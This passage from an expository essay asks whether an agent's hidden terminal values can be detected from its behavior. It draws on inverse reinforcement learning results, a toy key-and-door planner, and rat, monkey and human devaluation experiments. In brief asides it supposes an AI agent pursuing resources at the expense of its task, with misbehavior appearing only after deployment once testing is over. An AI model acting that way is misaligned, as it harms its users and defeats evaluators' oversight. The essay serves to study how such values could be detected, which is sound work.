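|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | takes it | 0 to 10 |
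| 5 | −3 | leaves it | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | leaves it | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.75 | takes it | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 | 0.125 | takes it | 1.875 to 2.5 |
| 2.1875 | −0.1875 | leaves it | 1.875 to 2.1875 |

The search converges on the *indifference price*, the cost at which the agent is equally willing to take the key or leave it. With the door open, that price is b, which is 0 for the plain planner. A planner that dislikes keys has a negative price, so it takes one only if the observer pays it enough. The planner with b = −5, which looked normal in training, would refuse a free key and accept one only for a payment of more than 5 points.

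Repeating the search at a locked door separates the key's instrumental value from its terminal value. The bonus planner with b = 2 would give up as many as 12 points for a key there. Ten of those points are instrumental because they depend on the door, and the other 2 are terminal. The plain planner would give up at most 10 points, all of them instrumental.

The known task reward also gives us a unit for measuring b. Behavior can show how many points of task reward the agent will give up for a key, which is enough to predict its choices. Behavior alone cannot show b's absolute size, because doubling all of the agent's rewards would leave its behavior unchanged.

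Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complicated proof needs no task rewards and has the observer change only the environment. In the key example, the observer could offer the planner a choice between a useless key with no penalty and some chance of getting the 10 points behind the door. A planner with b = 2 is indifferent when that chance is 20%, since 0.2 × 10 = 2.

### Which bonuses the price test can find

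The two main results agree about state rewards, though they cover different kinds of reward. Ng and colleagues describe an endless variety of added rewards that never affect optimal behavior, but these shaping rewards belong to moves from one state to another. Amin and colleagues find that only a constant stays hidden when a reward belongs to a state, as in the binary search, where the agent gets the same amount in a state wherever it came from. For a shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to depend only on the new state, the potential Φ must be the same everywhere, which makes the added reward a constant.

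Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same pattern in research on learning rewards from experts. An observer who knows one expert's complete policy in one environment can identify the reward function only up to potential-based shaping. If the observer can also assume that rewards depend only on the state, they can identify the function up to a constant.

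An agent could value keys in several ways that lead to different results in the price test. If it gains 2 points once from a key and keeps them, it will give up at most 2 points for the key. If it gains 2 points and gives them back at the end, it will give up nothing. If it gains half a point for every step on which it holds the key, the most it will give up depends on how long it can hold the key. Without discounting, that is 2 points for four steps and 5 points for ten. The observer can tell a one-time bonus from a bonus per step by changing the length of the episode.

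A repaid bonus is probably not a terminal value in the ordinary sense. A traveller who enjoys getting foreign coins, but is exactly as sorry to part with them at the airport, would not give up anything to have had them. Someone who values money for itself would give up other things to get it, as would an AI agent that gathered resources at the expense of its task. The kind of terminal value that people worry about therefore leads the agent to give up something else in at least some situations, and an observer can look for those situations.

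Amin and colleagues call the ambiguity that remains "merely representational", because it has no effect on behavior in any new task. Whether a larger ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to know. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test for this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. The data are sufficient if any two reward functions that would produce the same data would also give the same answer to the observer's question.

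Locked-door episodes are enough to predict what a planner will do at the next locked door, but not at an open one. Skalse and colleagues state the general point: if two reward functions produce exactly the same expert behavior, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

### When the assumptions fail

The price test assumes that the agent plans optimally, fully understands the new task and faces whatever tasks the observer chooses. For example, an agent that suspects the key may still be useful will give something up for it even if b is 0.

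The cached agent breaks the first assumption. Its stored number for fetching the key is about 9, which already includes the usual penalty of 1. If it subtracts any extra penalty from this number but still ignores the door, it will give up as many as about 10 points for a useless key, and the observer will conclude that b is 10. That amount is not evidence of a terminal value, and it will fall as unrewarded trips lower the stored number.

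Occasional mistakes are a smaller problem. In a common model of an imperfect agent, called *Boltzmann rationality*, the agent makes small mistakes often and large ones rarely. It takes a key less than half the time when that means giving up more than b, and more than half the time when it means giving up less. The observer can therefore repeat each offer and go by the agent's majority choice.

Under this model, even mistakes in training are informative. Suppose the agent's odds of choosing the better of two actions are e to the power of half the difference in value. At a locked door, fetching the key is worth 9 points more than leaving it to the plain planner, and 11 points more to the bonus planner with b = 2. The plain planner would mistakenly leave the key about 1.1% of the time, and the bonus planner about 0.4%. An observer with enough episodes could tell them apart without ever opening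 the door, although two perfect planners would behave identically there.

That inference depends on the observer correctly modeling how agents make mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can have the wrong model and still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies in that environment, provided the agent sometimes tries every action and takes the best ones most often. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how error-prone the agent is. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no such guarantee if the model is wrong in any way. The majority choice at each price is therefore safer evidence about b than the exact rate of mistakes in training.

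A wrong discount factor causes more trouble. Skalse and Abate proved that reward functions which are indistinguishable at one discount factor can have different optimal policies at another, unless the agent's actions make no difference to what happens next. For example, at a discount factor of 0.9, the repaid bonus consisted of a gain of 1.8 points, a loss of 0.2 for each further step of holding the key, and a loss of 2 at the end. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 gets the same rewards but gives less weight to the later losses. If the episode ends one step after the agent picks up the key, the bonus is worth 1.8 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, so the agent will give up as much as 0.8 points for a useless key. If the episode goes on for a long time, it will give up almost 1.6.

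Skalse and Abate find the result surprising because researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate an agent used. They add that the theorem is about whether the optimal policies are exactly the same. Two close rates will presumably give similar policies, but Skalse and Abate did not analyze that case.

Even when behavior clearly reveals a terminal value, the largest one-time penalty an agent will accept for it may not show whether the agent values it highly or is just patient. Suppose an agent can keep a useless key forever and gets its first bonus for holding it one step after picking it up. The agent would accept a penalty of up to 1.8 at pickup if its bonus is 0.2 per step and its discount factor is 0.9, or if its bonus is 1.8 per step and its discount factor is 0.5. The observer can avoid this problem by instead applying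 a penalty on every step that the agent receives the bonus. The agent then keeps the key if the bonus is larger than the penalty, whatever its discount factor. The binary search of Amin and colleagues has the same advantage, because the task reward and the intrinsic reward arrive together on every step.

Real agents may not discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people seem to discount hyperbolically, meaning that their impatience is greatest for short delays. A simple hyperbolic rule gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Under this rule, a gain of 2 points now and a loss of 2 points three steps later add up to 2 − 2/4 = 1.5. The agent would therefore give up 1 point to take a useless key, even though it later loses the whole bonus.

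Short-sighted planning has a similar effect. If a planner counts only the rewards from the next n steps, the shaping rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). It can change this sum by choosing where it will be after n steps. A planner that looks one step ahead counts the 2 points for picking up the key but not the later repayment. At an open door, it expects −1 + 2 = 1 and takes the key.

Short-sightedness also changes what success in training shows. A one-step planner that values only what is behind the door expects −1 from fetching the key even when the door is locked, so it never fetches the key and never gets the 10 points. To succeed, it needs something that makes a key worth more than 1 point as soon as it has one, such as a terminal bonus, a repaid bonus or a stored estimate of what keys lead to. An observer who knows that a successful agent can look only one step ahead can therefore rule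 out the plain planner without further tests.

Usually the observer does not know how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that takes the key to an open door might be a far-sighted planner that keeps its bonus or a one-step planner whose bonus will be taken back later. A test can separate these two by ending the episode when the agent picks up the key, so that the one-step planner's bonus would be taken back on the same step. The one-step planner then leaves the key, while the far-sighted planner still takes it. But there is no general solution. Skalse and Abate describe work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on programs that infer both an agent's reward function and its way of planning from a single stream of behavior. If such a program selects the simplest combination overall, it always has degenerate solutions available that miss the agent's real values.

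The observer may also be unable to choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues show that the observer then may never learn the agent's intrinsic reward, since the same task could keep coming back and provide no new information. Their method still limits how many seriously wrong predictions the observer makes. It tracks every intrinsic reward that fits the behavior so far and predicts from the middle of that set, so each serious mistake rules out a large part of the set. With d unknown numbers and a tolerance of ε, the number of serious mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), even if an opponent picks the tasks.

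This gives someone testing an AI agent only limited reassurance. The bound limits the total number of surprises, but not how late they come or how harmful they are. An agent could complete a long series of tasks without surprising anyone because none of the tasks offered a useless resource, and the first surprise could then come after the agent is deployed.

In an intermediate case, the environment is fixed but the observer can choose the task rewards. This is enough to reveal a terminal value for the key, because the observer can leave the door locked and put no reward behind it. Fetching the key is then worth b minus the reward lost in fetching it, just as if the door were open. It would not be enough if every path led past the key and the agent picked it up automatically. All policies would then collect the same bonus, so no choice of task rewards could reveal it.

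### Observing several environments

If nobody can set the rewards, an observer may still be able to watch the same kind of agent in more than one environment. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is enough to identify the reward function. The experts in the paper share a reward function and maximize reward plus a term that favors varied behavior, so they take every action with nonzero probability, and those probabilities give information about the reward.

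They start from an earlier result by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch about a single environment. For any assignment of values to the states, there is a reward function under which the observed policy is optimal and the states have exactly those values. So one expert's behavior in one environment doesn't show how much of a state's attraction is reward received there and how much is the prospect of later reward.

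A second environment helps because a different set of moves is possible there. The observer has one unknown for each state in each environment, or 2|S| unknowns for |S| states. The reward function must be the same in both environments, which gives equations linking these unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that the equations determine everything except that constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough.

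One experiment used a grid world with 100 squares and varied how often the agent's moves went astray. The randomness was 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, and this difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Changing only the discount factor, with the randomness fixed, also worked.

A variation on the key example shows what a second environment adds. Suppose the agent gets 2 extra points for fetching a key and loses 2 points for unlocking a door. At a locked door, the two cancel out, and the agent earns 9 points, as the plain planner does. At an open door, there is nothing to unlock, so the agent keeps the 2 points and fetches a key even though fetching it subtracts 1 point. Because the bonus cancels out in only one environment, watching both reveals it. If the agent instead had to give back the bonus at the end of every episode, whether the door was locked or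 open, the bonus would stay hidden in both. The rank condition fails in that case, because it holds only when no added reward except a constant cancels out in both environments.

Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with a variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent and everything else in the environment. An agent might get an extra point on every sunny day, but it can't change the weather, so it gets these points whatever it does.

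The observer may still be able to predict what the agent will do. In a grid world with wind, Rolland and colleagues could not recover the true reward from any number of experts. But they could use the reward inferred from four experts under different wind conditions to train a policy that was optimal under new conditions. It also helps to know what the reward might depend on. In a model of a firm deciding how much to invest, productivity changed on its own and the reward was not identifiable. Once they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover the weights exactly.

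These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank condition can mislead without that knowledge. In their example, an expert's reward function favors one of two states. The expert's actions don't affect which state it reaches in the first environment, and barely affect it in the second. The two environments satisfy the rank condition, but the expert also looks almost optimal for the opposite reward function, which favors the other state. An agent trained on that opposite reward does badly in a third environment, where actions matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are.

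The key example has the same problem. Planners that succeed when the door is always locked will all do nearly the same thing when it is locked 99% of the time. An environment with an open door reveals far more. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the error. But their error measure mostly ignores differences that barely affect behavior, so more demonstrations of the same kind are no substitute for changing the environment.

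## What do animals do when the outcome they worked for loses its value?

In the key example, opening the door makes the key useless, but the 10 points behind the door keep their value. Psychologists who study animals more often devalue the reward itself, which is like leaving the door locked and spoiling what is behind it. This procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, goes back to experiments by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson in the early 1980s. They wanted to know whether a rat that gets food by pressing a lever presses it for the sake of the food. A typical experiment has three steps.

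1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less attractive. One way is to let the rat eat as many as it wants. Another is to inject it with lithium chloride after it eats them, so that it comes to connect the pellets with nausea.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts its presses. Control rats take the same test, but for them the pellets have kept their value.

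De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that devaluation directly reduces pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces the pellets and judges the pellets by its present needs. Psychologists call an action that meets both conditions *goal-directed*. A *habit* is an action triggered by a cue in the surroundings, such as the sight of the lever, regardless of what the outcome is now worth.

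After moderate training, rats press less for a devalued food than for one they still want, so their pressing is goal-directed. Adams found that rats trained for much longer kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food.

Suppose the three agents in the key example learn, without making any trips, that there is now nothing behind the locked door. The plain planner leaves the key, while the cached agent and the bonus planner with b = 2 fetch it, just as they did when the door was open. A rat that stops pressing was therefore pressing for the pellets. A rat that keeps pressing may be using an old estimate or may value something about pressing for its own sake, and this test alone cannot distinguish the two.

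### Why the test withholds the outcome

If the lever delivered pellets during the test, even a rat with only cached values would learn to stop. The cached agent gets −1 for each trip to the empty room. Its stored value moves halfway to −1 each time, from 9 to 4, 1.5, 0.25 and then −0.375, so it stops after four trips. A control agent whose room still holds the reward earns 9 on every trip and carries on, so the difference between the two would look just like planning.

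When the experimenter withholds the outcome from both agents, both earn −1 per trip and their stored numbers fall together. Any difference between them must then come from what the devalued agent learned before the test. Because pressing fades in both groups, the tests often last only three or ten minutes.

Turner and Balleine (2023) ran both kinds of test on the same animals in *Stimulus control of habits*. They trained 20 rats to press one lever during one signal and another lever during a second signal, for the same sucrose pellets. Then, on three days in a row, they let half the rats eat the pellets and made them ill afterwards. These rats pressed about as much as the controls when there were no pellets in the test, but less than the controls when the pellets came back. The rats had an aversion to the pellets, but it affected their pressing only after they encountered the pellets again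 at the levers.

Turner and Balleine warn that the evidence for such a habit is a null result, meaning no difference was found between two groups. A confused rat might also press as much as the controls. They therefore checked whether each signal still made the rats press mainly the correct lever, and it did.

In a second experiment, one of the two signals became unreliable during the last three training sessions, so that pressing could earn pellets only half the times it came on. After the illness, the rats pressed less than the controls during the unreliable signal but just as much during the reliable one. A lasting desire for the pellets does not easily explain this persistence, because the pellets were the same in both cases and the desire should have kept the rats pressing during both signals.

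### Planning and cached values

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan explained habits with the same contrast as that between the plain planner and the cached agent. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) review this line of work in *Navigation through the complex world*. Animals tend to plan when they have little experience or when the best action keeps changing. They tend to rely on cached values once the same action has been best for a long time.

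The cached agent shows why this would be sensible. Its estimate for fetching the key reaches half the true value after one attempt and 99.9% of it after ten. Planning is much more accurate at first, but later it takes more work to reach almost the same answer.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) explains that when something changes, a planner usually has to correct only the affected part of its model, whereas an agent with cached values has to relearn every value that depended on what changed. On this account, an overtrained rat keeps pressing because it is using a value it calculated when it still wanted the food, not because overtraining gave it a new desire.

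Mugan and colleagues describe a maze task in which rats switch between the two methods. The rats run down a central track and turn left or right for food, and the experimenter sometimes changes the rule without warning. At first the rats hesitate at the junction, turning one way and then the other. With practice they run the same path every time. The hesitation returns when the rule changes and fades as they learn the new one.

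But longer training does not always produce habits, even in rats. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, Iguchi (2017) compared rats trained for 2, 8 and 16 days, and only the 8-day group worked less once the outcome was devalued. The 16-day result fits the account of Daw, Niv and Dayan, but the 2-day result does not, unless those rats had not yet learned enough about the task to plan.

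The kind of reward can matter more than the amount of practice. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017) reports an experiment in which rats pressed a lever five times for each reward and were tested after 5, 17 and 43 sessions. In all three tests, rats trained with sugar water did not press less after drinking their fill of it, while rats trained with grain pellets did press less after eating their fill. The two groups had pressed at similar rates during training.

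### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Opening the door in the key example is an extreme form of another procedure, *contingency degradation*. The outcome keeps its value, but the experimenter weakens or breaks its link with the action, usually by providing the outcome even when the animal doesn't act. A goal-directed animal should then perform the action less often, while an animal acting out of habit should continue.

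Vandaele and colleagues also used this procedure. For three days, they gave rats a free reward between trials, so half of the rewards came without pressing. Afterwards, the rats that worked for grain pellets pressed as much as before. These rats counted as goal-directed on the satiety test but as habitual on this one. They also kept pressing after the researchers had paired the pellets with illness.

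An agent can pass one of these tests and fail the other because of how it stores predictions. Carvalho and colleagues describe a method, the *successor representation*, in which an agent stores which states each choice tends to lead to and separately records what each state is worth. In the key example, such an agent has stored that fetching the key leads to the room behind the door. If it learns that the room is empty, it stops fetching the key at once. If the door is open instead, its stored prediction is out of date, and it keeps fetching keys until it learns that it can reach the room without one.

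This would explain why the pellet-trained rats responded to satiety but not to free rewards. It would not explain why they also ignored the illness, which changed the value of the pellets but not how the rats got them. Vandaele and colleagues leave the inconsistency for further research.

### When a cue outlives the food it signaled

A habitual lever press is a poor model of a means that has become an end, because the rat may not value anything it gets by pressing. A closer case is the *conditioned reinforcer*, a once neutral stimulus that animals will work for after it has repeatedly preceded a reward. The glossary of a 2013 review, *The amygdala*, describes the usual test. An animal first learns that a tone comes before food. It then gets a new lever that turns on the tone but brings no food, and another that does nothing. If it learns to press the lever for the tone, the tone is a conditioned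 reinforcer.

The animal might still press for the tone because it expects food to follow. John Parkinson and colleagues ruled this out in an experiment that Rigoli (2025) discusses in *On the origin of the reward function*. Their rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The researchers then devalued the sugar water by pairing it with illness, and gave the rats a lever that produced only the cue. The rats still pressed it. They had never pressed this lever for sugar water, so an old habit could not explain the pressing. The cue itself seems to have gained value for them.

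Rigoli also reports a later study by Kathryn Burke and colleagues that supports this finding. Rats appear to need the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when they work for a cue as a means to food, but not when they work for the cue as an end. The two kinds of motivation may therefore depend on partly different circuits.

Value can also pass from one cue to another. In *second-order conditioning*, which Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland studied in the 1970s, animals learn that one cue, such as a light, comes before food. A second cue, such as a tone, is then presented before the first, without food, and the animals begin to react to it as well. When the experimenters then devalued the food, the animals stopped reacting to the first cue but kept reacting to the second. Rescorla and colleagues found something similar with electric shocks. Rats that had learned, by repeated exposure,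 that the first cue no longer brought a shock still reacted to the second.

So the cue further from the food depended less on the food. Rigoli takes this to mean that the animals treated the nearer cue partly as a means and the further one purely as an end. But the evidence for the further cue is weaker than Parkinson's, because the researchers measured only how animals reacted to the cue. Rigoli notes that no one has tested whether animals will work for such a cue after the food has lost its value.

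The order in which an animal learns the links also matters. Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, reversed the order used in second-order conditioning. Their rats first learned that cue A came before cue B, when neither meant anything, and only then that B came before sugar pellets. The rats looked for food in response to A, though A had never come before anything valuable. The researchers then made some of the rats ill from the pellets. On the first few trials afterwards, these rats responded much less to A than rats that still liked the pellets.

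In both procedures, one cue leads to a second and the second leads to food. In second-order conditioning, the second cue is already valuable when the animal learns about the first, so the first can acquire a stored value of its own. In the procedure that Hart and colleagues used, the second cue had no value yet when the rats learned about the first cue, A, so the rats had to work out later that A led to food. Hart and colleagues point out that if A had a stored value, some responding to it should have persisted after the food was devalued, and they found none. The devaluation test involved only 13 rats, but it suggests that what an animal expects from a cue does not determine how the animal values that cue.

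### Rigoli's argument

Rigoli argues that these experiments show a change in the animal's own reward function. On his account, a cue that repeatedly comes before food acquires a cached value. When the animal later plans, it treats this value as the reward for reaching the cue. The cue is then an end in the sense that the animal values it in its own right when planning.

Rigoli argues that a cached value can be part of a reward function, and that it is too strict to exclude it by definition because it is an estimate of future rewards. If animals can learn new ends at all, he argues, the learned value has to come from somewhere, and cached values are a natural source.

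He also offers an evolutionary reason. A chess player can't work through every possible continuation, and hunting was probably no simpler for our ancestors. If something like money leads to good things in most situations, an animal can avoid a lot of planning by seeking it and ignoring the details.

But an agent could behave as Parkinson's rats did without any change to its reward function. Suppose the reward function still gives nothing for keys, and there is nothing left behind the door. The agent finds a new button that takes away 1 point and gives it a key when pressed. It looks one step ahead and then uses a stored value of 10 for holding a key. It expects −1 + 10 = 9, so it presses the button, though it has no habit of doing so.

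If each useless key halves the agent's stored value for the key, that value falls from 10 to 5, 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625. The agent stops after four presses, because the key is now worth less than the 1 point each press subtracts. The bonus planner with b = 2 still gains a net 1 point from every press, so it never stops.

Animals behave more like the agent with the stored value. Rigoli reports that they gradually stop working for a conditioned reinforcer when it keeps appearing without any reward. He doubts that the value has disappeared altogether, because an extinguished reaction to a cue can return when the animal meets the cue in a different place. No one has tested whether animals will also start working for the cue again, or whether longer training changes how well a conditioned reinforcer survives devaluation.

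Rigoli could answer that if experience can add a terminal value to a reward function, it can also remove one. That is possible, but then the fading would no longer distinguish his account from the simpler one. Parkinson's experiment does show that animals can attach value to a thing as well as to an action, and then use that value to learn new ways of getting the thing.

Rigoli thinks that people can also acquire ends by watching others. In one study, giving children aged 3 to 5 plastic discs for correct answers improved their work only after they had seen other children receive the discs. Rigoli concludes that the discs had become an end, because the children had never seen them lead to anything else. But the children might have guessed that the discs were good for something because others were getting them, or might have wanted them in order to be like the other children.

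### Rats that do not know the food has lost its value

An animal can also keep working because it has not learned what the outcome is now worth. Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed one group until they were full. In a test without food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing brought food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. According to Rigoli, they had eaten this food only when hungry, and had to taste it while full to learn that it was worth little to them in that state. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*.

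A plain planner would make the same mistake if it didn't know the room behind the door was empty. Experimenters therefore have to make sure an animal has experienced the devalued outcome before they call its persistence a habit.

Animals sometimes keep working for an outcome even after experiencing its loss of value. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, Vandaele, Guillem and Ahmed (2020) let 20 rats choose between a lever for water sweetened with saccharin and a lever for an injection of cocaine. The rats chose cocaine only about 27% of the time. The researchers then made half of them ill after drinking saccharin, and these rats cut their intake from 26.9 to 4.3 ml over three sessions. In a test where neither lever delivered anything, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, as the controls did. Letting rats drink their fill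 of saccharin before the test made no difference either.

This result was surprising because earlier research had suggested that rats remain goal-directed when they choose between two rewards. The preference was not fixed, however, since rats in previous experiments from the same group shifted towards cocaine when saccharin required more presses or was more dilute. Those rats experienced the change at the levers, where feedback could revise a cached value. Another possible explanation for the illness result is that the rats may not have expected the saccharin at the levers to make them ill, because they had learned their aversion in a separate room and showed it there again after the test.

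Rats can even become more sensitive to devaluation as they train. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity* (Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues, 2020), a lever slid into the chamber for 10 seconds before food arrived, and the rats did not have to touch it to get the food. Some rats, called *goal-trackers*, went to the food cup when the lever appeared. Others, called *sign-trackers*, went to the lever and handled it, as if the signal itself had become attractive.

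After five training sessions, sign-trackers handled the lever as much when full of the training pellets as when full of ordinary chow. After 17 sessions, they handled it less when full of the pellets. Goal-trackers responded to devaluation at both stages. If practice simply turned the lever into an end, the sign-trackers should have become less sensitive to the value of the pellets.

The sign-trackers did not become sensitive to every kind of devaluation. When Keefer and colleagues made another group ill from the pellets after 17 sessions, the rats kept handling the lever. The researchers suggest that this test requires more inference. A rat that has just filled up on pellets can go by how it feels, but one that became ill elsewhere on an earlier day has to work out what the lever now leads to.

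### Overtraining people

The effect of long training is harder to find in people. In a 2009 study of 31 people, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that those who had pressed keys for snacks over three days were less sensitive to devaluation than those who had done so for one day. De Wit and colleagues later tried to produce the same effect in five experiments and failed each time.

In the first experiment, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two training trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference to how selective people were. A version with loud noises instead of shocks gave similar results with up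 to 96 trials per signal. In a game with fictitious coins, 160 repetitions produced no more mistakes than 32.

The last two experiments repeated Tricomi and colleagues' procedure with real snacks. At New York University, the one-day group pressed an average of 1,897 times and the three-day group 8,642 times. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Both groups cut back on pressing for that snack to about the same extent. The other experiment, in Amsterdam, also found no effect of training.

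People may still have habits despite these failures. A person who has just watched someone remove an electrode can easily work out that there is no shock left to avoid. De Wit and colleagues suggest that telling people an outcome has lost its value may encourage them to think about their goals, and that this overrides any habit they have formed. But the snack experiments used a less explicit method and failed too.

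Researchers have had more success with other tasks. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports that participants responded inflexibly after about an hour of training. But the experimenters had to exclude about half the participants in one version of the task and 30% in another, and they have not yet checked whether the results match people's habits in daily life.

Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) moved the experiment out of the laboratory in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. Participants could open a phone game whenever they liked to look for gold, which was worth real money. Each entry cost a little gold. On the third day for one group and the tenth day for two others, the game displayed a message that the warehouse was full, so any more gold found that day would be worthless.

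All three groups opened the game much less after the announcement, but the drop was smaller after longer training. In Gera and colleagues' statistical model, entries fell to about 12% of the previous day's level in the short-training group, and to about 23% and 28% in the other two. A separate score for how well each person adapted averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. People who trained for longer were also no more likely to open the game at all. Some of the remaining entries may have been deliberate, because the rules required at least five entries a day and people may have paid the small cost to be sure of staying in the game.

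## Do animals and people pay for information or control they cannot use?

Devaluation can show that a rat keeps working for food it no longer wants, but not how much the rat values what it works for. The price test from the key example can measure a terminal value if the thing on offer has no use. Researchers have run such tests on animals and people mainly with information and control, which are both useful in most situations outside the laboratory.

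Suppose the room behind the locked door holds 10 points half the time and is otherwise empty. An agent that fetches the key every time averages −1 + 5 = 4 points. If it can look through a window first, it fetches the key only when the room is full and averages half of 9, or 4.5, so the look is worth 0.5 points to the plain planner. If the door instead opens by itself and the agent gets whatever is inside, looking early doesn't change what it gets, and the plain planner would give up no points to look.

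### Monkeys that want early news

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave two rhesus macaques a choice much like this one. On each trial, a monkey looked at one of two colored targets and a few seconds later received a large or a small amount of water. Both amounts were equally likely whichever target it chose. One color produced a symbol that showed which amount was coming, while the other produced a symbol picked at random. After a few days of training, one monkey chose the informative color about 80% of the time and the other nearly always.

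Monkeys preferred early information about water even though choosing it got them no extra water. Knowing that water was coming could have let them get their mouths ready and enjoy it more. To address this, the researchers delivered the water straight into the mouth, so the monkeys didn't have to lick for it. They also ran a second task in which an informative symbol appeared on every trial, 1.5 seconds before the water. The monkeys could now prepare equally well after either choice, but they still preferred to know sooner. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the two colors, the monkeys switched to the newly informative one.

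If the monkeys gave up nothing for the news, their choice does not show how much they valued it. An agent that valued a look through the window at only 0.01 points would still look every time if it lost nothing by looking. Tommy Blanchard, Benjamin Hayden and Ethan Bromberg-Martin therefore tested whether monkeys would give up water for the news. Their monkeys chose between gambles that differed in how much water they could win and in whether they found out at once if they had won. According to the University of Rochester, the monkeys would take the informative gamble even when its winnings were up to 25% smaller.

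In the key example, an even chance of 10 points is worth 5 on average, and an even chance of 7.5 points is worth 3.75. An agent that is indifferent between the 7.5-point gamble with a look and the 10-point gamble without one values the look at 1.25 points. But the monkeys were more curious when the stakes were higher, so the value they placed on information was not a fixed bonus like b.

### Mice and people

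Mice also give up water to learn early whether water is coming. Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex*, trained thirsty mice to poke their noses into a center port, where a smell signaled whether to go left or right. Both sides gave water on a quarter of trials after a 10-second wait. On one side, a second smell revealed whether water was coming, while on the other side the second smell did not predict water. When the mice could choose, they went to the informative side 78% of the time. They still preferred it when it gave less water, and the researchers estimated that the information was worth 4 to 6 microliters of water to them. Only six mice were tested with unequal amounts of water, compared with 36 in the main experiment.

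The mice might have chosen early information because it let them avoid a pointless wait. Mice that smelled an odor signaling no water stopped licking and left the port, while uninformed mice stayed and licked for water that usually didn't come. Bussell and colleagues checked where the informed mice went and found that they stayed near the ports instead of roaming the box. The team also ran a version in which every trial gave a signal two seconds before the outcome. Mice now left both ports during the wait and came back if they expected water, yet they still chose early information 81% of the time. Bussell told Thau (2026), in *Wouldn't you like to know?*, that her team struggled for a long time to find a version of the task they thought would work.

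People also pay money for news they cannot use. In 2016, Daniel Bennett and colleagues reported two experiments with 80 participants, who could pay to find out early whether they had won a lottery. Paying did not change their chances of winning, but they still gave up considerable amounts of money to know early. A model in which people dislike long periods of uncertainty fit their choices well.

### When the news itself is pleasant

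An animal that gives something up for information may want to hear good news rather than to know things in general. In the monkeys' task, a symbol for a large reward should acquire value of its own because water follows it, as other conditioned reinforcers do. At first sight, this doesn't explain a preference for the informative color, because that color also leads to bad news. If a good-news symbol is worth 10 and a bad-news symbol 0, they average 5, the same as a meaningless symbol.

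The average rises if a monkey overvalues good news. Suppose it overvalues a good-news symbol by a third, and a win on the informative gamble yields 7.5 points instead of 10. The good-news symbol is then worth 10 to the monkey, and the informative gamble is worth 5, the same as the uninformative one. This monkey would accept a 25% cut in winnings even if it placed no value on knowledge. It would also give up more reward at higher stakes, as the real monkeys seem to have done. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge that their experiment cannot rule out this kind of explanation.

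*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* and *The value of what’s to come* develop a related model in which people enjoy looking forward to a reward, and a pleasant surprise increases that enjoyment. In this model, early good news provides the surprise and leaves time to look forward to the reward.

Brain recordings do not easily decide between these accounts. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that dopamine neurons which responded to the prospect of water also responded to the prospect of information, more strongly in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. But the model in *The value of what's to come* also predicts a dopamine signal at that moment, because early news changes how much enjoyment a person can expect.

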